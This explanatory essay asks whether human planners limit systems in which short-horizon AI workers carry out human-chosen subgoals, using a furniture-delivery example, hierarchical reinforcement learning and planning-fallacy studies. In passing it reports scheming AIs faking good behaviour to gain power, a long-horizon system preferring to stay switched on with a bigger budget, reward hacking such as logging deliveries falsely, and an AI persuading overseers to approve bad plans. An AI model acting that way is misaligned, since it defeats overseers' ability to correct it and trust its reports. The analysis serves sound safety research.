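# Human planning quality as the ceiling on human-directed AI systems

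## What does it mean for people to plan and AI to carry out the steps?

Some AI safety researchers propose that people decide what to do and in what order, while AI systems carry out the steps, each of them short and with a clear end. An ordinary firm works in roughly the same way, with a manager setting tasks for staff. But AI systems may eventually become much better than the people directing them at any task those people think to assign. Human judgment could then be the limit on what gets done.

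### A shop with late deliveries

Suppose a furniture shop delivers with its own vans and wants fewer late deliveries. Its manager thinks the drivers lose time on the road and asks for better routes. Every evening, an AI system takes the next day's addresses and promised delivery times and computes which van should go where, and in what order.

The manager is the planner, meaning the person or group that decides which subgoals the system pursues and in what order. A subgoal is an intermediate result that planners ask for because they expect it to serve the final goal. Better routes are a subgoal because nobody at the shop wants them for their own sake. The manager asks for them based on a guess about why deliveries run late. The worker is the AI system that carries out a subgoal. (The drivers are people, so they are not workers in this sense.) In a fuller plan, the manager might first ask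 for a month of driving times, then for routes that use those times, then for a text message telling each customer the expected hour of arrival, and might give each step to a different worker.

A short-horizon worker, which researchers also call myopic, is an AI that its developers have trained or set up to aim only at the result of the current step, without regard to later consequences. The route worker has a short horizon if it aims only to produce tonight's route sheet, and a long one if it aims to reduce late deliveries over the coming year.

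METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a well-known measure with a confusingly similar name. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the system can complete with a given reliability, often 50%. This measures task difficulty, so a system could finish a job that would take a logistics expert a week without pursuing any outcome later than the moment it hands the job in.

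### Why people propose it for safety

The worry behind the proposal is scheming. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the word for an AI that fakes good behaviour during training to get power later. Such an AI wants power because it has a goal that extends beyond the episode, the stretch of activity that developers score in training. Carlsmith thinks training models to pursue long-term goals makes such goals more likely.

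Suppose the shop gives an AI the whole problem of cutting late deliveries over the next year, by any legal means. Anything that happens during the year can then affect whether it succeeds. Its goal is at risk if the owner switches to a cheaper system in March, cuts the delivery budget, or adopts a stricter definition of "late". A system that plans well would find, without any malice, that staying switched on with a bigger budget and a looser definition helps under almost any circumstances. The route worker has no such reason to stay switched on, because replacing it tomorrow morning wouldn't make tonight's route sheet any worse.

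People also keep the decisions whose effects come late. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI's work poisoning the drinking water a century from now, which nobody wants, and he suggests that people can guard against such harms by working out for themselves what a model's proposals would do. At the shop, new routes might save twenty minutes a day by cutting the drivers' lunch breaks, and the drivers might then quit in spring. A worker with a short horizon gives no weight to what happens in spring, so the manager has to foresee it. The less a worker looks ahead, the more the protection depends on the planner's foresight.

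In practice, developers want an AI to have some concern for the future. Carlsmith points out that a company that trains a model to be harmless wants it to refuse help with a bomb even if the bomb would go off ten years later. He also grants that developers may lack the control over a system's goals that they would need to keep its horizon short, and that someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-horizon system into a long-horizon one. People also usually want long-term results, such as the highest profit a company can make in a year, so a company that hands the whole problem to an AI might do better than a rival whose people do the planning.

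### Approval and outcomes

Whether a worker has a short or a long horizon depends a good deal on the feedback its developers train it with. Outcome feedback means training or steering an AI by what happened after its actions. At the shop, someone would wait a month, count the late deliveries, and adjust the route worker to do more of what it did before the good weeks. Approval feedback means training or steering an AI by how good a step looks to an overseer before the AI takes it. The dispatcher reads the route sheet before any van leaves and marks it good or bad, and nobody changes the mark if the vans turn out to be late.

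Outcome feedback can teach a system things that no one at the shop knows. For example, it might learn that deliveries near the stadium go wrong on alternate Thursdays. But it can also learn to cheat. If the count of late deliveries comes from the drivers' handsets, a system with access to those records could learn to log each sofa as delivered when the van turns into the street. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score by means that the people who set the score would reject. Approval feedback prevents much of it because a dispatcher will mark down steps that make no sense to them, but those may include a useful detour around the stadium on a Thursday.

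Approval can take long-term effects into account. In the training method *MONA* (2025), for instance, approval is an overseer's estimate of how much a step improves the prospects for what follows, so a worker can learn to take steps whose benefits come later while the overseer does the looking ahead. Outcome feedback, in turn, does not always encourage long-term planning. If developers score only tomorrow's driving time, the worker has little to gain from anything later, whereas a score that depends on the whole year's late deliveries can give it a reason to plan further ahead.

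Outcomes are also hard to obtain for some kinds of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning (training by reward) has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when someone chooses a new direction for research. Success is similarly hard to judge when a manager chooses a subgoal.

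### How much present AI use looks like this

Software development is the clearest case. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding tool, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). People made about 70% of the planning decisions, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, made about 80% of the execution decisions. In a typical session, the person wrote about four prompts, and each prompt led to around ten actions.

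Those shares count all decisions equally, though one bad choice about what to build can matter more than fifty choices about files. Anthropic also left out sessions that run without a person in the conversation, which it calls a substantial share of activity, so people probably make fewer than 70% of the planning decisions across all use.

The line between planning and execution is blurry. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers rarely hand over a complete specification and instead refine the request turn by turn, often changing direction once they see what the agent produces. The 20,574 sessions it studied included 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back against something the agent had done. In about 27% of those episodes the agent had misread the request, and in 44% of the misreadings the developer had left out something that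 mattered. One agent took "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages to click through. The agent made a small planning decision because nobody else had made it. An order for "better routes" leaves a similar gap, since the shortest route may not be the one that keeps the most promised delivery times.

AI companies organise some of their own research this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes systems that carry out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, by the company's count, AI agents now do three days' work for every day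 its human researchers put in.

The steps AI can carry out are no longer small. After METR updated its measurements in November 2026, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes setting sixteen agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that can build the Linux operating system's kernel.

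An AI that can finish a task may not do so reliably. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). It also matters who wrote the task. The software tasks behind METR's time horizons are self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a computer can score, so METR's staff had done most of the planner's job before the AI started. When METR gave models the much more open-ended task of designing new AI evaluations, its employees judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

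In some fields, it is already doubtful that people plan better than AI. In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic set Claude agents to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents finished in eleven days. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's, and proved them, so they did nearly all the planning as well as the work. A company that leaves planning to people, at least where a machine can check the result, may be giving something up for safety.

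### The objection

This division of labour could give up a lot, because some tasks may be both long-term and too hard for people to plan. Carlsmith raises and answers this objection, and says that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on AI risk, give it more weight than he does. In the version he describes, keeping the world safe requires a "pivotal act", a large undertaking that stops anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. People cannot work out how to do it, so a very powerful AI has to, and that AI must optimise for long-term consequences. The division of labour was meant to avoid this sort of system.

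The shop has a smaller version of this problem. If deliveries are late for a reason the manager would never think of, the manager will never order the step that fixes it, and the route worker can compute perfect routes for years without much effect.

Carlsmith doubts that the last step of the objection follows. He imagines someone who does not know how to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, and who asks an AI for plans and then for each next step. The AI cares only about the immediate reward for each suggestion, and it cannot seize control of the reward. If the person can recognise a good next step but cannot think of one, the AI's best way to earn its reward is to suggest steps that lead to the billion. The person can then use an AI with only short-term goals to achieve a long-term result they could not have achieved alone.

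That "if" matters a great deal. Carlsmith concedes that the tasks that matter most for safety may be too hard for people even to supervise, and that an AI able to persuade its overseer to approve a bad plan would produce plans that look good but don't work. He is optimistic about much of the work he has in mind, such as finding bugs in code or running short experiments, where people can check the results fairly quickly. It is much less clear that this optimism extends to a choice like the manager's, which may take a year to prove right or wrong. Can a system in which people choose the subgoals do better than those people's judgment?

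## In what sense can such a system do no better than its planners?

The claim that such a system can do no better than its planners has three possible meanings. It is false if it means that the system cannot beat what the planner would achieve working alone. It is true by definition if it means that the system cannot beat the best result reachable under the subgoals the planner chose. If it means that the system cannot beat what the planner would choose after seeing every option, its truth depends on how the people and the AI divide the work.

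### The shop in numbers

Suppose the furniture shop could prevent 60 late deliveries a week with the best possible routes, or 90 by correcting the dates it promises, because its sales staff keep promising dates its vans can't meet. It has the money for only one of these projects this year, and the manager picks routing. The route worker is half as effective as it could be, so it prevents 30.

The planning ceiling is the best result the workers can reach with the subgoals the planner chooses. At the shop, it is 60. Planning loss is the gap between the best achievable result and that ceiling, here 90 minus 60, or 30. Execution loss is the gap between the ceiling and what the workers deliver, here 60 minus 30, or 30. The two losses add up to the total shortfall of 60.

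Before the shop had an AI system, the manager planned the routes by hand and prevented 12 late deliveries a week.

| Who plans the routes | Late deliveries prevented | Planning loss | Execution loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The manager, by hand | 12 | 30 | 48 |
| A half-effective worker | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A perfect worker | 60 | 30 | 0 |

Even with the wrong subgoal, a perfect worker prevents five times as many late deliveries as the manager did, so the system can beat its planner working alone. But it still fails to prevent 30 late deliveries a week that no further improvement in routing would stop.

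One advantage of working alone is that managers hear about planning mistakes they might never hear about if they handed the routing to an AI. For example, a manager who drives a van for a week will hear from customers that the shop promised to deliver a sofa on Tuesday when it only reached the warehouse on Wednesday.

A task is execution-bound if its execution loss is larger than its planning loss, and planning-bound if the reverse is true. When the manager planned the routes by hand, the task was execution-bound, with an execution loss of 48 and a planning loss of 30. Any worker that prevents more than 30 late deliveries makes the task planning-bound, even though the manager plans no worse than before.

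The planning loss of 30 assumes a worker that could carry out either project perfectly. If the worker is only half as effective at both, switching to correcting dates would prevent 45 late deliveries instead of 30, a gain of only 15. If it is half as effective at routing but only 30% effective at correcting dates, switching would prevent 27 instead of 30, and the manager is right to stay with routing for now. A manager can make the best choice for the current worker and still leave a planning loss, which starts to matter as workers improve.

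In real cases, nobody knows the best achievable result, so the two losses are hard to tell apart. One way to isolate execution loss is to give the AI a plan that people already trust. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) did this with 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the customer's home store. The AI's plan for each task was the list of steps that experts had marked as required. The best of three small models from 2025 completed 36.4% of the tasks. If the experts' plans were sound, nearly all of the failures were execution loss. Stronger models would presumably fail less often, so the figure is weak evidence about AI today, but the method would work just as well on them.

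The execution loss also varies a lot from task to task. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), researchers had AI agents pick a type of plan and matched each type with software designed to carry it out. Success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but only from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The remaining failures on the software problems could come from bad plans or still-poor execution, and the success rates alone don't show which.

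### What the definition leaves open

By definition, no system can do better than its planning ceiling, so the shop can't learn from this how much it loses by leaving the planning to its manager. The loss could be 30 late deliveries a week, or none if the manager happens to pick the best project.

The planner can also raise the ceiling by setting a broader subgoal. If the manager had asked the worker to "prevent late deliveries" instead of to "plan better routes", the ceiling would have been 90, because correcting the dates would have been part of the job. A broad enough subgoal removes planning loss. But the worker is then doing the planning, probably over a long horizon, and people divided the labour to avoid that.

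The system can also be judged against what the manager would choose after seeing every option. Suppose the manager has never thought about the promised dates, but would pick that project at once from a list with an honest forecast beside each entry. The manager's informed choice is then worth 90, and a system limited to the manager's unaided ideas falls 30 short. If an AI writes the list and the manager picks from it, the system can reach 90.

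Now suppose the manager would still pick routing after seeing the list, perhaps because correcting the dates means a fight with the sales staff. If the workers do only what the manager orders, the system can't do better than 60. (There is a theorem that a robot which always obeys does no better than its orders.) But the shop could let workers object, or try each project for a month and keep the better one. Either arrangement might do better than the manager's informed choice.

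### Two exits from a room

Some of these ideas have exact definitions in hierarchical reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research in which a system learns to reach a goal by way of subtasks. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes a method in which a programmer splits a task into subtasks and specifies when each one is finished. An algorithm then learns a policy for each subtask, which is a rule that picks an action in every situation. The programmer roughly corresponds to the planner and the algorithm to the worker.

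Dietterich's main example is a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. The programmer splits the taxi's job into getting and delivering the passenger, and each of those into driving to a place and then picking up or putting down the passenger. While the taxi is driving, it can't try to pick anyone up. This restriction spares the algorithm from learning a lot of useless things, but a programmer who splits a task badly can rule out the best policy without noticing.

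Since the hierarchy may exclude the best policy, Dietterich defines two weaker standards. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest total reward of all the policies consistent with the hierarchy. In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

If the hierarchy contains only the subgoals that the planner ordered, the hierarchically optimal result is the same as the planning ceiling. At the shop, the manager ordered only routing, so the result is 60. If the hierarchy contained everything the manager might have ordered, the hierarchically optimal policy would include the best of those options, and the result would be 90.

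Dietterich illustrates the difference between the two standards with a robot that starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one. The robot loses one point for each move. The programmer defines two subtasks, leaving the left room and then going to the goal, and treats the left room's two exits as equally good. The goal is two moves from the upper exit and six from the lower one.

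Dietterich writes the value of starting a subtask as a sum, Q = V + C. V is the reward the robot collects during the subtask, and C, the completion function, is the reward it collects afterwards while finishing the larger task. Suppose a robot is two moves from the lower exit and four from the upper one. Q is −2 + −6 = −8 for the lower exit and −4 + −2 = −6 for the upper one, so the robot should go up. But a robot that has learned only to leave the room as quickly as possible compares the V terms, −2 and −4, and goes down, so its journey is longer than necessary even though it does each subtask perfectly.

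The short-horizon route worker is in this position. Two route sheets may both count as finished tonight, even though one of them will cause the shop to lose its drivers in spring. The sheets differ only in C.

The programmer can repair the robot's behaviour by attaching a value to each exit, −2 for the upper one and −6 for the lower. The robot then always leaves by the upper exit and takes the shortest possible route overall. In *MONA*, the overseer's approval serves a similar purpose. In both cases someone other than the worker has to know what the later stages are worth. Dietterich describes an earlier method, by Dean and Lin, that starts with guesses at the exits' values and corrects them after seeing how the whole task turns out. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the learning problem again after each correction, which isn't always faster than solving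 the original problem without a hierarchy.

The problem disappears if a subtask can end in only one way. It can also be much worse than a few wasted moves. Suppose the robot can also go west, and the programmer counts the right-hand room's subtask as finished when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most places in that room a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back through it, leaves the left room again by the nearest exit, and repeats this forever. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make.

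Under the definitions above, the robot's loss from taking the wrong exit counts as execution loss, because the same two subtasks allow a better journey. This is a little awkward, since the robot did exactly what the programmer asked. Execution loss can come from workers who do the job badly, but also from workers who do it perfectly without knowing what comes next. More skill won't remove the second kind.

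Dietterich accepts recursive optimality because it lets an algorithm learn each subtask without regard to its context and reuse the result elsewhere. Safety researchers who favour short-horizon workers also want them to ignore the wider context, but for a different reason.

### When a hierarchy costs nothing

The usual way to describe subtasks, as options, comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option is a course of action that lasts for some time, with a rule for where it can start, a policy, and a rule for when it stops. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, point out that a fixed set of options may exclude the best behaviour. In their example, a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors doesn't have to learn how to turn every handle, but the skill fails on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle.

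A hierarchy need not exclude any policy, though. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a basic action, such as one move north, as an option that lasts one step. A system that can choose basic actions as well as longer options can build the best policy one action at a time. Dietterich reports that Sutton and colleagues proved their learning method converges to the best policy in this case. He adds that it becomes hard to prove anything about how much the longer options speed up learning, and that they may slow it down.

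The shop's manager is already close to this position, and can give any order, from correcting the dates to dictating every turn a van takes. The shop still has 30 late deliveries a week because the exception also requires a top level that chooses well. In the mathematics, the top level learns to choose well by trying its options repeatedly and counting the reward. The manager picks only one project for the year and may never find out what the other would have done.

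*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, divides hierarchical learning into finding the best policy for a fixed hierarchy and finding the hierarchy itself. Better workers help with the policy, but the hierarchy stays the same unless what they learn can change it.

### Fixed orders, no news and a fallible top level

How strictly the planner limits the system's performance depends on whether the subgoals stay fixed once the planner has chosen them, whether the planner learns how the work is going, and how well the planner chooses.

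Fixed subgoals can do harm even when the planner chooses perfectly at the start. In one of Dietterich's experiments, a taxi's passenger has a 30% chance of changing destination once the taxi has driven one square. Under the hierarchy, a taxi that has set off for the old destination keeps going until it gets there. The hierarchical learner needed about 40,000 steps to reach the best result the hierarchy allows. A learner with no hierarchy took roughly twice as long to reach that level, but then kept improving until it reached the true optimum. The hierarchical system also reached the true optimum when Dietterich let it choose again at every step.

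*On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) calculates how much a system gains from being able to switch subtasks partway through. In its small grid world, each move loses one point, and the system learns which subtask to choose while the policies for the subtasks stay fixed. If the system learns on the assumption that it will finish every subtask, and does so, it needs 12 moves on average. If it learns the same way but can then reconsider at every move, it needs 11. If it also learns on the assumption that it can reconsider, it needs only 8. But if it learns on that assumption and then has to finish every subtask, it needs 14, the worst result. A manager might likewise order a risky pilot scheme because a review is planned after a month. If the review never happens, the shop may do worse than if the manager had chosen a safer scheme.

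A review is only useful if the planner learns something from the work. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, reports that plans an agent makes before it starts often break constraints that come to light only during the work. Aghzal and colleagues also let their web agents revise their plans once, after exploring the site. The new plans looked less like the human ones, and the agents completed substantially more tasks with them. Those agents did the replanning themselves, using what they had just seen. In a system that people direct, someone has to tell the manager what has come up, such as a sofa that only arrived on Wednesday, and the manager has to see that it matters.

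Klissarov and colleagues explain that a system that drops a subtask whenever continuing is worth less than choosing again does at least as well as one that never drops any, provided the subtasks' own policies and stopping rules stay fixed. This guarantee is related to the policy-improvement theorem, which underlies much of reinforcement learning. The proof assumes that the system knows exactly what each course of action is worth. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) points out that the guarantee fails for a learner that has only estimates, and estimates are all a manager ever has. For example, a manager who gives up on routing in March after one bad week may do worse than one who sticks with it.

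Even a system with exact knowledge can be limited by its hierarchy. Dietterich proved that reconsidering its choice at every step never makes his system worse, but he notes that the hierarchy can still keep it from considering the action that would help. Similarly, a manager who reviews the routes every Friday but asks only whether the vans should go a different way will never consider changing the dates.

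## How do the subgoals people set go wrong?

The shop's manager tries to improve driving when the problem is the promised dates, so the subgoal addresses the wrong cause. People can also choose a measure that may improve without progress toward the goal, dictate a method when they only care about the result, split a job so that the whole fails even though every part succeeds, put the steps in the wrong order, or stick to a plan after the facts have changed.

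A worker can get better at doing exactly what the order says or at working out what the manager wanted. How much either improvement helps depends on the manager's error, and some errors do more harm when the worker is very good at following orders to the letter.

### Wrong causes and dictated methods

In *Surprising but true*, the management researcher Paul Nutt (1999) analysed 356 of the managers' decisions he had collected over two decades. They came from medium-sized and large organisations in the United States and Canada, and concerned matters such as new products, equipment and staffing. He interviewed the people responsible and checked two years later whether the organisation still used what it had decided on. By that standard, about half of the decisions failed.

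In 92 cases the managers began by defining a problem and looking for its cause, as the shop's manager did. One case was in an Ohio department with a growing backlog of appeals over social security benefits. Its staff analysed the backlog and decided to handle similar claims in bulk, but the backlog grew until a claim took a year. The director then stumbled on a loophole that had accidentally relaxed the eligibility rules, and the legislature closed it.

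A better worker would have processed the claims faster, but they would have kept arriving for the same reason. It would presumably also have paid more people whom the legislature never meant to cover, and the shorter queue would have given the director less reason to investigate. Similarly, the shop's manager may be so pleased with the late deliveries a perfect route worker prevents that they stop asking about the ones that remain.

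People also go wrong by dictating a method. Suppose the manager orders a route sheet that gives each van its own district, because that was the only practical way to plan by hand. The shop wants sofas to arrive on time, and on some days a van should cross the town. The district rule might help a weak worker by leaving it less to work out, much as Dietterich's restrictions on his taxi did. But the rule does more harm as the worker improves, because a strong worker would find better routes without it.

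Nutt's managers most often began with a ready-made idea. They did so in 131 cases, and only 42% of the resulting solutions were in full use after two years. During an energy crisis, for example, an air-conditioning manufacturer gained the right to sell a solar heat pump in exchange for developing one of its parts, a heat wheel. The company spent eight years failing to find a material for the wheel that would both hold moisture and last. Its chief executive never considered a pump without the wheel, or another way to heat and cool homes cheaply. Skill can sometimes rescue a badly chosen method, and a better worker might have found the material. But the company might then only have got sooner to a product whose sales nobody had tried to forecast.

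Managers who set an objective and left the method open did better, and 58% of their 107 decisions were in full use. When an insurer threatened to cut its payments to a hospital, the chief executive set a savings target and let department heads decide how to meet it, and the negotiation succeeded. The case supports asking for results, but the department heads were managers themselves, so it doesn't show that giving an AI worker the same freedom would be safe.

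In his percentages, Nutt counted a decision as a success if the organisation adopted it and kept using it, regardless of whether the plan was good. In most cases his contacts chose which decision to discuss. Nutt also didn't assign tactics to managers at random, and it may be easier to set a clear objective for a decision that was going to go well anyway.

### Measures that come apart from the goal

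Suppose a manager of sofa deliveries asks for the vans to drive fewer miles. A mediocre worker saves miles by keeping the vans from crossing each other's paths, which also gets the sofas delivered sooner. A very good worker uses up those savings and then visits addresses in whatever order makes the route shortest, so a customer who was expecting a sofa in the morning gets it at five.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same course of events in training. Developers can't score what they really want, so they score a proxy for it. Early on, high proxy scores go with real quality, but later they stop doing so. This is what Goodhart's law predicts, since it holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The survey uses a strict definition of reward hacking from Skalse and colleagues, under which raising the proxy score lowers the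 expected result on the true objective, so a better optimiser does more damage where that definition applies.

It is less clear whether more capable AI systems do more damage in practice. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents could see some of a program's tests, but not the ones that checked whether it worked in realistic use. Strong and weak models both scored well on the visible tests. The stronger ones did better on the hidden tests because they were better at inferring the intended purpose of the specification, but none did as well on these as on the visible tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports far more gaming on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, though it had only nine ambiguous problems. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones gamed less, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates on the ambiguous problems.

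Training can also increase the damage from a bad measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison of two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which the one with extra reinforcement learning exploited loopholes 13.9% of the time and the other 0.6%. It warns against concluding from such figures that larger models cheat more or less in general. In the shop, a single round of training could both improve a worker's grasp of what the manager meant, which would reduce the damage from a bad measure, and train the worker harder on that measure, which would increase it.

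Planners choose narrow measures partly because they don't think of everything they care about. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list what mattered to them in choosing a business school, a decision they had already made. The students then ticked the objectives that applied to them on a list of 28. The 62 students with usable answers ticked 13.6 on average, but only 6.0 of those matched their own lists, and 71% of the students had left out at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest.

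Ticking an objective on a list is easier than thinking of it, so some of the ticks may have meant little. Bond and colleagues tried to allow for this by studying students who were choosing a summer internship at the time and had a week to think about it. These students also left out about half of their objectives, and they rated the missing ones 6.8 out of 9 for importance, against 7.4 for those they had listed. They gave only 2.9 to an objective the researchers had added as a check, so they weren't approving everything. Bond and colleagues report the same pattern among executives at Seagate, a disc drive maker, who were setting objectives for its new software business. A manager who asks for fewer miles may have left out the promised hours in the same way, and would agree at once that they matter if someone mentioned them. Software developers have long studied mistakes of this sort in requirements,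 the written statements of what a program should do.

### Parts that don't fit and steps in the wrong order

Suppose the manager gives routing to one worker and loading to another, and tells the loading worker to use as few vans as possible. It packs each van so tightly that the first customer's sofa ends up against the front wall, behind six others. Both workers have done their own jobs perfectly, but the drivers have to empty half the van at the first stop. A less skilled packer might have left enough space to reach the sofa, so a worker that is better at its subgoal can make the deliveries worse.

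Dietterich's robot made the same sort of error when it left the room by the nearest exit and then had further to go. The shop can fix its problem by telling the loading worker the order of the stops. A worker good at guessing the manager's purpose might ask for that order, but a short-horizon worker has no reason to.

Steps that are each worth doing can still cause trouble in the wrong order. Suppose the manager starts by texting customers their delivery times, and only afterwards asks for the month of driving times that would make the messages accurate. A worker that reaches every customer will break more promises than one that reaches half of them, and the shop can't unsend the messages. If it could, a fast worker would help, because it could redo everything in the right order within days. A better worker therefore does the most harm where steps are hard to undo.

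Nutt found that managers did better when they dealt early with the people a decision would affect. In 26 cases the manager began by showing those people how comparable organisations performed and explaining why something had to change, and 92% of these decisions were in full use after two years. When managers announced a decision by order, the figure was 35%. Nutt reports that the advantage held even where people had resisted at first, which makes it less likely that managers had only explained themselves when they expected people to agree. At the shop, this would mean showing the drivers the delivery record before the new routes arrive. If the shop skips that step, better routes are unlikely to make up for it, because drivers who resent being left out can resist good routes as easily as bad ones.

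### Plans that nobody revises

The manager might order routes that avoid a bridge under repair, then leave the order in place until autumn even though the bridge reopens in March. A better worker loses less time by finding cleverer detours, but this also makes the mistake harder to notice because the drivers complain less. The earlier calculations by Liu and Jing showed how much a system can gain from reconsidering partway through, but someone has to think of doing it. In the heat pump case, the chief executive gave up only when energy prices fell. Nutt blames such delays on reluctance to write off money already spent, fear of admitting failure, and subordinates who don't want to bring bad news.

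People also find it hard to learn from their own earlier plans. The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than half of the students finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it could.

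In another of their studies, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the work, 3% were about things that might go wrong, and 7% were about past projects. When the researchers asked students why they had failed to finish earlier work on time, the students gave reasons that were unlikely to recur. The shop's manager might likewise blame a bad autumn on the roadworks and plan the next one as before.

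Reminding people of past tasks didn't make their predictions much more accurate. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment. Those who only recalled how they had done on similar assignments remained too optimistic. Those who also described how they could end up finishing this one at their usual time were no longer biased: on average, they predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. But their average error was 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students who got no such help, because they now erred in both directions. Similarly, a manager who studies the record of past projects may become less optimistic but no better at predicting which projects will run late.

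These studies all measured students' forecasts of time rather than their choices of subgoals, and the students mostly met their real deadlines. The later paper *Backward planning* notes that researchers have found the same underestimates in work-related tasks, and Buehler and colleagues cite a study of engineers who regularly underestimated how long power station repairs would take. Large public projects may also overrun because their promoters deliberately give low estimates. According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, paying people for accurate predictions reduces the error, and paying them to finish quickly increases it.

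An overly optimistic manager can still choose the right project. If the manager underestimates the time needed for routing and for correcting the dates by the same proportion, the better project still ranks first. The students' forecasts ranked the theses fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. The bias does more harm to the timetable, for instance when a trial that should end before the December rush runs into it. A faster worker reduces that harm only for the steps it does, so it won't shorten the argument with the sales staff.

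### Sensible errors

All of these errors look bad compared with the choices of a planner who has unlimited time to think. Some psychologists argue that people's subgoals are a sensible response to having limited time.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, use the example of someone walking from work to the post office. The person rarely makes that trip but knows the way from a café to the post office, so they head for the café first. The paper's model values a subgoal by combining the steps and planning time needed to reach it with the value of continuing from there, which is Dietterich's sum with planning time added. If the direct walk takes ten minutes plus five to work out, and the walk by way of the café takes twelve minutes plus one to work out, the café route is faster overall, at 13 minutes against 15. Someone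 who ignored planning time would call the café route a two-minute mistake.

To test the model, Correa and colleagues had each person find their way around one of 30 small maps, each with eight places. People could see only the connections from where they stood, though a full map appeared between trips. Afterwards they said which place they would visit on the way from one point to another. The researchers excluded people who had wandered too much, leaving 806. The model predicted people's choices better than two rival theories of how best to split up a task. A simple rule of thumb, choosing the place that lies on the most shortest routes, predicted them better still. This rule gives nearly the same answers as the model, so people may use it as an easier substitute.

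People who named subgoals more often also took shorter routes, but the correlation was modest. A subgoal can also make things worse. In a simulation, someone wandering at random took longer to reach the goal when they had to pass through the midpoint first, because they would often have reached the goal without passing through it. *Learning to Decompose* reports that neural networks that learn to navigate such maps develop preferences like people's, which suggests that the preferences come partly from the structure of the problem. *A space of goals* points out that hikers in fog deliberately aim to one side of their destination so that they know which way to turn when they reach the river, though this looks like an error to an onlooker.

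This evidence supports the reply for small problems in which people have seen all the options, since every place on those maps was in view at some point. But the shop's manager has never thought of the promised dates, and no one can sensibly weigh thinking time against results for an option they haven't thought of. Plans that the planner could never have thought of raise a further problem.

Nutt's decisions are a rougher but more realistic test. The managers he studied weighed several options in fewer than one in five decisions. Those decisions succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the rest. *Rethinking out of the box*, an account of Nutt's work from the business school IMD, reports a larger difference. In that account, more than half of the single-option decisions failed, while under a third of the others did. In Nutt's earlier study of 168 decisions, *The Identification of Solution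 Ideas During Organizational Decision Making* (1993), managers succeeded most when they combined practices from several sources, but they seldom did.

Nutt doubts that managers skipped the alternatives for the sensible reason that finding them would take too much time or money. He found managers hurrying when nothing was urgent, and he reports that a wider search saved time overall because they had less to repair later. His evidence comes from interviews rather than experiments, so the 14-point difference may partly reflect which decisions got a wider search. Together with the example of Seagate's executives, his findings are fair evidence that people in organisations stop looking too early, but weak evidence of how much they lose by it.

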